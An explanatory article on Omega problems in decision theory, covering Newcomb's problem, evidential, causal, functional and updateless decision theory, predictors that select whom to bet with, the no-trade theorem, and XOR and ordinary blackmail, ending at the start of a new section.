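# Omega Problems and Betting on One's Own Situation in Decision Theory

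## What is an Omega problem, and what does it mean to bet on one's own situation?

An Omega problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes of its choices. An honest and highly reliable predictor, called Omega, forecasts what the agent will do, then uses the forecast to set the agent's payoffs or to decide whether to make the agent an offer at all. Theories of rational choice that agree about ordinary decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella or buy insurance, disagree about these cases, so philosophers use them to find where the theories differ.

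The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Omega has already predicted the choice. It put the million in box B if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left box B empty if it expected the agent to take both or to choose at random. The agent knows these rules and knows that Omega is right with probability R. Nobody will touch the boxes before the agent chooses.

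| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that Nozick called the occasion "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick published his analysis in 1969. Martin Gardner discussed the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and many readers wrote in. In Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from people who had tried to resolve it. Eighty-nine of the writers would take only box B, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed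 some way of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory.

Nozick's predictor was a nameless "Being", perhaps a graduate student from another planet. The name Omega goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, in which the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right 100 times out of 100. The post was out by June 2008, when another blogger copied the passage into *Decisions* (2008). The name became standard on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started the next year. LessWrong's *Omega troll* says the character has made no known errors in hundreds of experiments. Such a predictor may not be possible to build, but the arithmetic of Newcomb's problem also works with a far less accurate one.

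### Evidential and causal decision theory

According to the two theories that have dominated the debate, the agent should maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Dollars stand in for value here. The probabilities are the agent's credences, or degrees of belief. An agent that thinks box B is nine times as likely to be full as empty has a credence of 0.9 that it is full.

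Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, and holds fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two in a common form. Let A be an act, K the facts that the act cannot causally influence, C the facts that it can, and u the value of the result:

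EDT: value of A = Σ_K Pr(K | A) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

CDT: value of A = Σ_K Pr(K) Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

The lines differ in one term. EDT uses the probability of K given that the agent performs the act, whereas CDT uses the unconditional probability of K. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the contrast in statistical notation: EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who do a, and CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made agents do a. In both cases the agent works from its own model of those averages.

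In Newcomb's problem, K is whether box B is full. For an agent following EDT, the sums are:

Take only box B: R × $1,000,000

Take both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher value whenever R exceeds 0.5005. With R at 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. (The agent must give each act at least some credence, because nobody can condition on an event of probability zero.)

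The 0.5005 threshold assumes that Omega is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. For the million in box B to outweigh the thousand in box A, Pr(full | one-boxing) must exceed Pr(full | two-boxing) by more than 0.001. If Omega's accuracy is R for both groups, this gap is 2R − 1, so R must exceed 0.5005. Now suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and a forecaster predicts two-boxing every time. The forecaster is right 99% of the time, but box B is always empty and the gap is zero. R therefore has to mean accuracy about each kind of chooser separately. Nozick added that readers who wrote in with the 0.5005 figure had assumed that a dollar is worth the same to a millionaire as to anyone else, and the cutoff moves if it is not.

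For an agent following CDT, let p be its credence that box B is full. Nothing it does now can change the contents, so the same p goes into both sums:

Take only box B: p × $1,000,000

Take both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every p, and so for every R. If the agent knows how it reasons, it expects Omega to have known too, and so expects to get only $1,000. A two-boxer can accept that the box is almost certainly empty and still see no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Nozick pointed out that many letter writers missed this and thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor.

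Nozick used a case about paternity to argue that even a real correlation between act and circumstance is not enough to justify acting on it, and that the act must influence the circumstance. A man knows that one of two men was his father. One of them carried a dominant gene that kills people who inherit it in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he picks baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the son's choice is evidence about who his father is but cannot change it.

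He cautioned that one cannot settle a hard case just by finding an easy one that resembles it, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. An obvious candidate is that Omega did something very like studying the agent's reasoning and then arranging the situation in response, whereas the father did not arrange to carry the gene or not based on his son's reasoning.

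### Functional and updateless decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on that difference. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and tell the agent to choose as if it were setting that output wherever anyone runs or models the function. They compare the agent and Omega's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither has any effect on the other. Formally, the agent picks the act a that maximises

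E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where V is utility, P holds the agent's credences, x is what it has observed, and G is a map of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets one variable by hand and recomputes everything downstream of it, leaving the rest alone. An agent following CDT applies "do" to its physical act. An agent following FDT applies it to the output of its decision function, and Omega's prediction lies downstream of that. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that the formula for FDT therefore has the same shape as the one for CDT, with a different boundary around K. In Newcomb's problem with R at 0.99, the agent again compares $990,000 with $11,000, and takes one box.

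The sums match those under EDT, but for a different reason, as a medical case shows. Suppose that a lesion gives people a taste for smoking and also causes cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent following EDT in its standard form refrains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Agents following CDT or FDT smoke. The lesion computes nothing about the agent's decision, so both theories keep it in K, as they would the father in Nozick's story. FDT has an unsolved problem of its own, because a function that returns "one-box" on some input does so by mathematical necessity, yet the agent has to reason about what would follow if it returned something else. Yudkowsky and Soares take the map G as given and concede that nobody yet knows how to work out such a map from observation.

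Updateless decision theory (UDT) moves the standpoint from which the agent judges its options. Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009, before the theory had its name. Dai put the reader in the place of an AI that can inspect its own source code and must return some output for the input it receives. An agent following UDT carries out the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. A policy is a rule that says what to do after each possible observation, such as "take one box if box B looks full, and both if it looks empty". To judge a policy or a bet ex ante is to judge it from before the agent learns anything about its situation: a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads has an ex ante value of $5, even if the coin then lands tails. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision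 Theory*, gives the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E),

where E ranges over the ways the world might run, U(E) is how much the agent values each, and M(f, E) is the probability it assigns to E if it implements f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, before any input arrives. When it receives input X, it returns f*(X).

Dai used the example of an urn to answer the worry that an agent that never updates its credences cannot learn. The urn holds five red balls and five white. Before each ball is drawn, the agent must state a probability that it will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The policy with the best ex ante score is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is also what ordinary updating recommends. The two methods recommend different actions only where the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another, and a predictor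 can easily create that dependence.

FDT and UDT are closely related. In the formula above, an observation determines which output the agent sets, but the agent does not rule out the possibilities that the observation excludes, so FDT is also updateless in that respect. The theories can still differ in whether the agent chooses a single act or a whole policy. For example, two instances of one agent might be in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one presses a left-hand button and the other a right-hand one. An agent that picks the best act for its own room number, with no fixed idea of what its counterpart will do, has no reason to prefer either button. An agent that picks a whole policy can choose "left in room 1, right in room 2" and win every time. Dai's first version of UDT also had the weakness of choosing single acts. *UDT1.01* contrasts version 1.0, in which the agent considers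 changing only its own move, with version 1.1, in which it optimises the whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they also prefer to define FDT over policies, although the formula they print ranges over acts. FDT is still mainly a claim about what depends on an agent's decision, while UDT is mainly a claim about the moment from which to evaluate that decision.

### What makes a choice a bet on one's own situation

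Box B works like a betting ticket that pays $1,000,000 if Omega predicted one-boxing and nothing if Omega predicted two-boxing. The agent holds the ticket whichever act it picks, and decides only whether to give up $1,000. When someone bets on a horse, their decision doesn't change the horse's chances, so they can use the same credence for every option. With box B, the agent's act is evidence about whether the ticket wins, and a follower of FDT would add that the prediction depends on the decision. An agent following CDT still uses the same credence for both acts, as it would for a ticket on a horse.

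A choice is a bet on one's own situation when its payoff depends on a fact about the agent's circumstances, and the predictor, Omega, either set that fact or chose to make the offer by modelling the agent. The fact might be what Omega predicted, why Omega approached this agent and not another, which way a coin fell, or whether the agent is the original, a copy or a simulation.

Some of these are matters of self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is within a world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives an example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, but still does not know that he is Lingens or that he is in that library. If a passing student offered him an even-money bet that he was in California, he would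 be betting on a fact about his own situation. This would not be an Omega problem, because nobody chose his location based on a prediction of his answer. He could bet according to his credence that he was in California. The smoking case is not an Omega problem for a similar reason, even though the lesion correlates with the choice.

Philosophers also use bets to test whether an agent's beliefs and choices are consistent. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 on heads and another $6 for a ticket worth $10 on tails, and so will spend $12 to collect $10. The bookmaker can arrange this knowing only the agent's credences, without forecasting anything. A loss to Omega need not come from inconsistency, since Omega may know something about the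 agent that the agent does not.

### Four structures

Omega's prediction can enter a problem at different points. In Newcomb's problem, **the prediction fixes the payoff**. Everyone gets the same offer, and the prediction determines what it is worth. This can be true even when the agent sees what the boxes contain. In Gary Drescher's version, both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts $1 million in box B if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Agents following CDT or EDT take both boxes if they see the million, and because Omega predicts this, they almost never see it. An agent following FDT leaves the $1,000 and usually finds box B full.

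In some problems, **the prediction decides who gets an offer**. In one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of being left behind at $1,000,000. A traveller who would pay therefore loses $10,990 on average (a 99% chance of paying $1,000, and a 1% chance that the driver misjudges her and leaves), while one who would not pay loses $990,000. Once in the city, however, a traveller gains nothing by paying, so agents following CDT or EDT would keep the money. Knowing this about themselves, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them. An agent following FDT pays. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem has the same structure as the transparent version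 of Newcomb's problem, and that anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes is responding to irrelevant details. The problems do differ in one way that matters for betting, because everyone in the transparent problem gets to choose between boxes, whereas nearly everyone who reaches the city is someone who would pay. A traveller who arrives therefore has evidence about what kind of agent she is.

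Omega may also be unnecessary if several instances of the agent face the same choice. Suppose two psychological twins in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If they differ, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction. A CDT agent defects because its choice has no effect on its twin's, while EDT and FDT agents cooperate. A problem can also involve both a predictor and a second instance. A predictor that runs a detailed simulation of the agent to forecast its choice creates another instance of it, and an agent that knows this may be unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulation.

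Several instances can also occur one after another in a single life, which makes self-locating beliefs relevant to the decision. In a case from Isaacs and Levinstein, captors toss a coin in private and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes, red with 90% probability after tails and green with 90% probability after heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too, and the captors then erase his memory of the round. John sees red. He does not know which round it is, but he is certain that he decides the same way every time. If he does not pay, his credence in torture is 0.9. If he pays, he may be in a red-then-red sequence, where the second flash is not evidence about the coin and his credence should still be 0.9, or in a green-then-red one, where the flashes cancel out and it should be 0.5. Since he can't tell which,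 his credence falls between the two, and an agent following EDT pays for the better news. Agents following CDT or FDT keep the dollar, because the coin has already landed and no one consulted a model of John before tossing it. Isaacs and Levinstein regard this as a more damaging case against EDT than Newcomb's problem. They acknowledge that it rests on a disputed view of how John should form self-locating credences, and that on one rival view paying would bring him no better news.

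Finally, **the payoff may depend on what the agent would have done if a coin had landed differently**. Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents following CDT or EDT refuse at this point, although before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing.

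## How can a predictor single out the agents most likely to be wrong?

A predictor can win money from agents with entirely reasonable beliefs by choosing which of them to bet with. Suppose that a building has two kinds of room, A and B, which look the same from the inside. It holds 1,000 agents, 900 in A rooms and 100 in B rooms, and all of them know these figures. Each agent's credence that it is in an A room should therefore be 0.9. Omega knocks on an agent's door and offers a bet that wins the agent $1 in an A room and loses it $4 in a B room. The bet looks attractive:

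0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $4 = +$0.50

If Omega makes this offer at every door, the calculation is right, because the agents together win $900 and lose $400, an average gain of $0.50. But suppose Omega knows which room each agent is in, and knocks at every B room but at only 5% of the A rooms. It then makes 145 offers, 100 in B rooms and 45 in A rooms. If everyone accepts, the agents win $45 and lose $400, an average loss of about $2.45.

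An agent that knows how Omega chooses doors can work this out from a single knock. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being in a B room given an offer is

Pr(B | offer) = (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 0.145 ≈ 0.69,

and the bet is worth 0.31 × $1 − 0.69 × $4 ≈ −$2.45. The agent was right to be 90% sure of being in an A room before the knock, and is right to be only 31% sure after it.

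The bet costs four times as much in a B room as it pays in an A room, so the agent needs odds of at least 4 to 1 in favour of A to break even. If Omega visits all of the B rooms and a share s of the A rooms, the odds of A after a knock are 0.9s to 0.1. These equal 4 to 1 when s is 4/9, or about 44%. The odds depend only on the ratio of the two visiting rates. An Omega that visited 10% of the B rooms and 0.5% of the A rooms would make far fewer offers than one that visited all of the B rooms and 5% of the A rooms, but each offer would be just as bad.

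An agent usually won't know how Omega chooses. Suppose it has a credence of q that Omega selects doors as described, and 1 − q that Omega knocks on every door. An agent in an A room then expects a knock with probability 1 − 0.95q, which falls below 44% once q exceeds about 0.58. The agent can therefore accept even if it thinks selection is slightly more likely than not, but not if q is above that threshold.

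Agents following any of the four main decision theories refuse the bet if they know the visiting rates. An agent following UDT refuses without updating on the knock, because the policy of accepting has an ex ante expected value of 0.9 × 0.05 × $1 − 0.1 × $4 = −$0.355. This is the expected loss of $2.45 per offer multiplied by the 14.5% chance of receiving one. The theories agree because Omega's choice of doors depends only on the rooms, not on what anyone would do.

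### Willingness to bet as evidence

Economists found the same inference in the study of markets. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop should speculate on it. They proved a no-trade theorem for risk-averse traders who agree about how to interpret evidence and who start from an allocation that no trade could improve for one of them without hurting another. If it is common knowledge that each trader finds a trade acceptable (each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), then private information gives them no reason to make the trade. Since nobody needs insurance, they would trade only in the hope of an advantageous bet, and the other side's willingness to accept suggests that the bet is not advantageous.

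Their numerical example shows how far a trader has to carry this reasoning. With names and a grain price added, it runs as follows. Ann wins $1 from Bob if the price rises and pays him $1 if it falls. One of five signals occurs, with these joint probabilities:

| Signal | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

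Ann learns only which of the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the signal, and Bob learns only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. Suppose the signal is 3. Ann sees {3, 4} and assigns a probability of 2/3 to a rise, while Bob sees {2, 3} and assigns a probability of 2/3 to a fall. Each expects to profit from betting against the other, and they bet if they are naive.

A little second-guessing does not stop them from betting. Ann can ask whether Bob would find the bet attractive after signal 3 and after signal 4. His credence in a fall would be 2/3 after signal 3 and 5/9 after signal 4, so he would find it attractive either way. His acceptance therefore seems uninformative, and she bets anyway.

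Ann also needs to consider what each of them would do after every signal. Bob would refuse after signal 1, because he would know that a rise had an 80% chance. So if Ann saw {1, 2} and Bob accepted, the signal would have to be 2. A fall has a 75% chance after signal 2, so Ann should refuse whenever she sees {1, 2}. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse whenever he sees {4, 5}. Ann, who has seen {3, 4}, can conclude that Bob will accept only if the signal is 3. After signal 3 the odds are even and the bet's expected value is zero, so Ann will decline if she is at all averse to risk. In a footnote, Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who would not join a club that would have him as a member.

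An agent in the building faces a simpler version of Ann's problem, because Omega's information is complete and its visiting rates are known. In both cases, the agent should value the bet assuming that the other party wants to make it. The other party's motives determine how much that assumption matters. A farmer who sells grain in advance may only want insurance, and a predictor that leaves boxes containing a million dollars for people to take may not care about money. An offer from either is weaker evidence that the agent is wrong than an offer from someone who bets only to win.

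### The bookmaker's information rule

In the building, Omega profits by choosing which person to bet with. It could also bet with only one person and choose the proposition. Suppose an agent has 1,000 opinions, is 90% sure of each, and is right about 900 of them. The agent is well calibrated, but loses $400 if Omega offers bets only on the 100 false opinions, at the same stakes as before. Omega could also choose the occasion. Suppose a commuter believes each morning that the train has a 90% chance of being on time. Even if this is accurate over the long run, the commuter will lose every bet if Omega offers one only when it knows the train is late.

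The arithmetic is the same whichever of these Omega chooses, but the victim's chance of noticing the selection differs. The commuter will soon see that the train is always late on the days when Omega appears. An agent that Omega visits only once can't see such a pattern, and can learn of the selection only from other agents or by thinking about why Omega would come.

Philosophers who test beliefs with Dutch books exclude this kind of advantage. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Brad Armendt imagines a "cunning bettor" who knows the odds at which the agent must accept bets of any size, but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. A sure loss must then result from the agent's odds, because the bettor has nothing else to exploit.

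*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) applies the restriction to the whole process by which bets reach the agent, a point Conitzer credits to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Even if the bookmaker is ignorant, the timing of the offer carries information when someone else prevents the bookmaker from making it on certain days. By this standard, a bookmaker who tried every door in the building but found most of the A rooms locked would be as bad an opponent as Omega.

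A useful check is to tell the agent the bookmaker's entire strategy in advance. If the strategy uses only what the agent knows, the agent can never learn anything from an offer, and an agent that still accepts a sure loss has made a mistake somewhere. Conitzer contrasts this with a bet that a bookmaker offers only on Mondays to Sleeping Beauty, who cannot tell Monday from Tuesday. If she knows the rule, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday and decline.

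Omega fails this check in the building example, because an agent that learns the visiting rates lowers its credence from 0.9 to 0.31 and stops betting. Losing to a predictor that selects which agents to visit is therefore not a Dutch book. An agent that knew how Omega chose and bet anyway would be ignoring evidence, which is a mistake under every theory of choice considered here.

### Omega and Omicron

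The agents so far could protect themselves by treating an offer as bad news. Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, shows how a predictor could exploit that habit. The day before a US presidential election, a voter thinks each candidate has a 50% chance of winning. A man offers her a bet that pays her $20 if candidate one wins and costs her $10 if candidate two wins. By her credences, the bet is worth $5 to her. But the man profits on average only if candidate one's chance is below a third, and if he is betting thousands of dollars, he has probably looked into it. Rischel concludes that she should move her credence towards the odds on offer, by an amount that depends on how much she already knows. If she moves too little, better-informed people will take her money, but moving all the way in response to a five-cent bet would make her very easy to fool, though hard to profit from.

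The writer gwern pointed out in a comment on the post that bookmakers face the same problem with their customers. They limit well-informed bettors to small stakes but still want some of their bets, because those bets show where the odds should be.

Suppose that two superintelligent predictors, Omega and Omicron, both know who will win the election and how the voter will respond to any offer. Omega mainly wants money, so it looks for the most profitable bet that she will accept. Omicron mainly wants her to hold false beliefs about the election, so it looks for a bet that she will refuse but that will push her credence a long way in the wrong direction. One of them offers her a bet, and she doesn't know which.

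| The voter's response to such offers | Who has reason to approach her | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Omega | She loses money |
| Refuses and moves her credence towards the offered odds | Omicron | She is misled |
| Refuses and keeps her credence | Neither | No offer comes |

If she would accept the bet that pays $20 on candidate one, Omega offers it when candidate two is going to win, and she loses $10. If she would refuse it and lower her credence in candidate one, Omicron offers it when candidate one is going to win. If she would raise her credence instead, Omicron offers it when candidate two is going to win. She can stop Omicron from exploiting her only by leaving her credence unchanged.

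Rischel calls the resulting situation perplexing. A voter who is sure she will refuse the bet has reason to think the offer came from Omicron, which looks for people who will refuse. In that case the bet would win. She still should not take it, because if she were someone who took such bets, the offer would have come from Omega.

An agent following CDT has no stable answer. If it is sure it will refuse, it attributes the offer to Omicron and wants to accept. If it is sure it will accept, it attributes the offer to Omega and wants to refuse. It is indifferent only when it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the offer came from Omega, because the $10 loss is then twice as likely as the $20 gain. An agent following EDT refuses, since accepting would be evidence that the offer came from Omega. Agents following FDT or UDT refuse because a policy of accepting leads Omega to make the offer.

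XelaP, another commenter, replied that the puzzling situation never arises if the predictors are good enough. They would foresee that this voter will neither bet nor change her mind, so neither predictor would approach her. The reply seems right for perfect predictors. Imperfect ones will occasionally make an offer by mistake to someone known to refuse, who must then decide whether to keep a policy whose main benefit was to prevent the offer. A third commenter, Jiro, doubted that the predictors could exist, because a voter might decide by simulating them, which would require them to solve the halting problem (deciding, for any program, whether it ever stops). XelaP answered that they need to predict only this voter, not every possible program.

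### XOR Blackmail

A predictor can also get people to pay for worthless reassurance by choosing when to demand money. Levinstein and Soares (2020) discuss such a case, called XOR Blackmail, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter demanding it. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of "the house has termites" and "she will pay" is true. She has now received the letter, which explains all this.

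Suppose that the chance of termites was 1% before any letter, and that the predictor never errs. The possibilities are:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Ex ante, a policy of paying costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. A policy of refusing costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying therefore costs $990 more and protects the house from nothing. (Levinstein and Soares put the gap at $1,000, because their sums charge the fee even when no letter comes. The verdict is the same.)

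An agent following EDT still pays. Given that the letter has arrived, paying implies that the house is sound and refusing implies that it is infested, so the agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. An agent following CDT refuses, because the house either already has termites or doesn't, and paying $1,000 won't change that. An agent following FDT also refuses, because its decision affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

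The last two agents would disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an infested house whose owner has refused to pay. If she follows CDT, she thinks the letter would still have come and she would have been $1,000 poorer, which implies that a perfect predictor would have erred. If she follows FDT, she thinks no letter would have come.

The letters create a selection effect much like the one in the building. Among 1,000 homeowners who would pay, the 990 with sound houses receive a letter, while among 1,000 who would refuse, the ten with termites do. Each group has ten infested houses, and the first group also pays $990,000 in total. But someone who compared only the recipients would conclude that paying saves $999,000.

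A fallible predictor can run the same scheme. Suppose it correctly predicts 99% of payers and 99% of refusers. Once an agent receives the letter, the probability of termites is about 0.0001 if it pays and exactly 0.5 if it refuses. An agent following EDT therefore pays, because its expected loss is about $1,102 if it pays and $500,000 if it refuses. Before any letter arrives, however, the expected cost of a policy of paying is about $980 higher than that of a policy of refusing.

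Philosophers have often defended EDT by arguing that an agent who knows its own mind will not mistake correlation for influence. In Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", a smoker who notices a craving already has the evidence that lighting a cigarette would have provided, so refraining brings no further good news. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence fails here because the letter ties the termites to the payment itself, not to any inclination the agent could notice beforehand. Even an agent that is almost certain it will pay still expects termites if it doesn't. Requiring the agent to remain content with its choice once it expects to make it doesn't help either, since an agent that expects to pay is content to pay. The only exception they find is an agent that gives paying a probability of zero, which leaves the value of paying undefined, but someone would already have to have persuaded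 that agent that it will refuse.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents an earlier version with larger sums. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher with access to its source code sends a message, under the same exactly-one rule, asking for $100 million. A system that follows EDT pays, so it receives the message whenever there is no scandal. It therefore has a 99.6% chance of paying $100 million because of a risk with an expected cost of $600,000.

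Levinstein and Soares think the case refutes EDT and supports the philosopher David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the case supports the charge, but they prefer their own example of the captive John, who pays to rig a warning light, because it needs no exotic predictor and John tampers with the signal directly. They also report an objection from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who would call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommended manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that made everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend that. But whatever the behaviour is called, the $990 payment is hard to excuse, because an agent following EDT would itself have paid up to that amount, before any letter came, to be rid of its disposition to pay.

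The same structure works with good news. In the online discussion *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, Omega offers the agent £10 and announces a prediction that the agent will refuse it if and only if an envelope from Alpha contains £1,000,000. One commenter would refuse the £10, believing this is the only chance of finding the million. Another replies that refusing affects only whether Omega turns up. Suppose the envelope is full half the time. An agent that would refuse the £10 then gets £500,000 on average, while one that would take it gets £500,005, because it also collects £10 whenever the envelope is empty.

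### Ordinary blackmail

Paying does not prevent the harm in XOR Blackmail, but it does in ordinary blackmail, so agents following CDT pay there as well. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that demands $1,000 from the victim and publishes the information unless the money arrives within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

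| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR Blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Ordinary blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

With the program running, an agent following CDT or EDT chooses between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. It pays, and it receives the demand because the blackmailer can foresee this. Both agents would have paid in advance for a way to bind themselves to refuse. An agent following FDT needs no such device. Even after receiving the demand, it reasons that if its decision procedure returns "pay", the blackmailer sends the demand and collects, whereas if it returns "refuse", she almost certainly leaves the agent alone. Soares's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) states the idea in its title. With a perfect predictor, a firm refusal is inconsistent with ever receiving the demand.

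How far this goes depends on how often the blackmailer errs. Suppose she always targets agents that would pay, and mistakenly targets a fraction e of those that would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000, so an agent following FDT refuses if e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, and the agent would pay. (They print the second figure as 0.011%, evidently a slip.)

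At the 0.09% rate, the demand still reaches nine of every 10,000 agents that would refuse it. These nine refuse and lose $1 million each, or $9 million in total. Ten thousand agents that would pay lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Refusing costs less overall, but each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sides with the nine. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a victim who can avoid ruin by paying a reliable but fallible blackmailer $1. The victim is certain never to be in a similar position again, so refusing won't deter anyone in future. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. An FDT agent reasons that someone who refuses would probably not have received the demand, but Schwarz replies that the demand has already come: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent would refuse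 to pay only if the blackmailer wrongly targeted fewer than one refuser in a million. Refusers would then very rarely face the demand, but any who did would still be ruined.

The first commenter on Schwarz's post defended FDT by arguing that the case is impossible if the predictor is perfect, and that otherwise refusing turns out well in more situations than it turns out badly. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he disputes that this is the right test. He would ask which theory gives the better result in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it, and by that standard the agent that pays does better. He admits that he cannot prove his test is right, and that neither side can refute the other from neutral premises.

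dxu, a LessWrong user whose argument another commenter quoted to Schwarz, questions whether the victim is entitled to assume that the blackmail is really happening. A predictor has to consider what the victim would do on receiving the demand, so the reasoning in the story could belong to the real victim or to a hypothetical one who exists only in the forecast. By refusing, the victim makes it very likely that the situation is only hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him otherwise. The reply is convincing if a forecast is only a description of what someone would do. It is less so if the forecast is a detailed simulation, because the simulated victim would be equally sure of being real.

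Schwarz also doubts that anyone needs a new decision theory to resist blackmail. A victim who follows CDT but is proud or vengeful enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse, and a competent predictor will leave that victim alone. Only the agent's desires have changed, so it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz does not mind this, since he considers two-boxing correct and thinks such situations practically never arise.

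## How can a predictor profit when an agent bets on what was predicted?

In the cases so far, predictors made money by choosing whom to approach. A predictor can also profit by offering everyone the same bet, if the bet is about its own prediction and it can forecast which side each agent will take.

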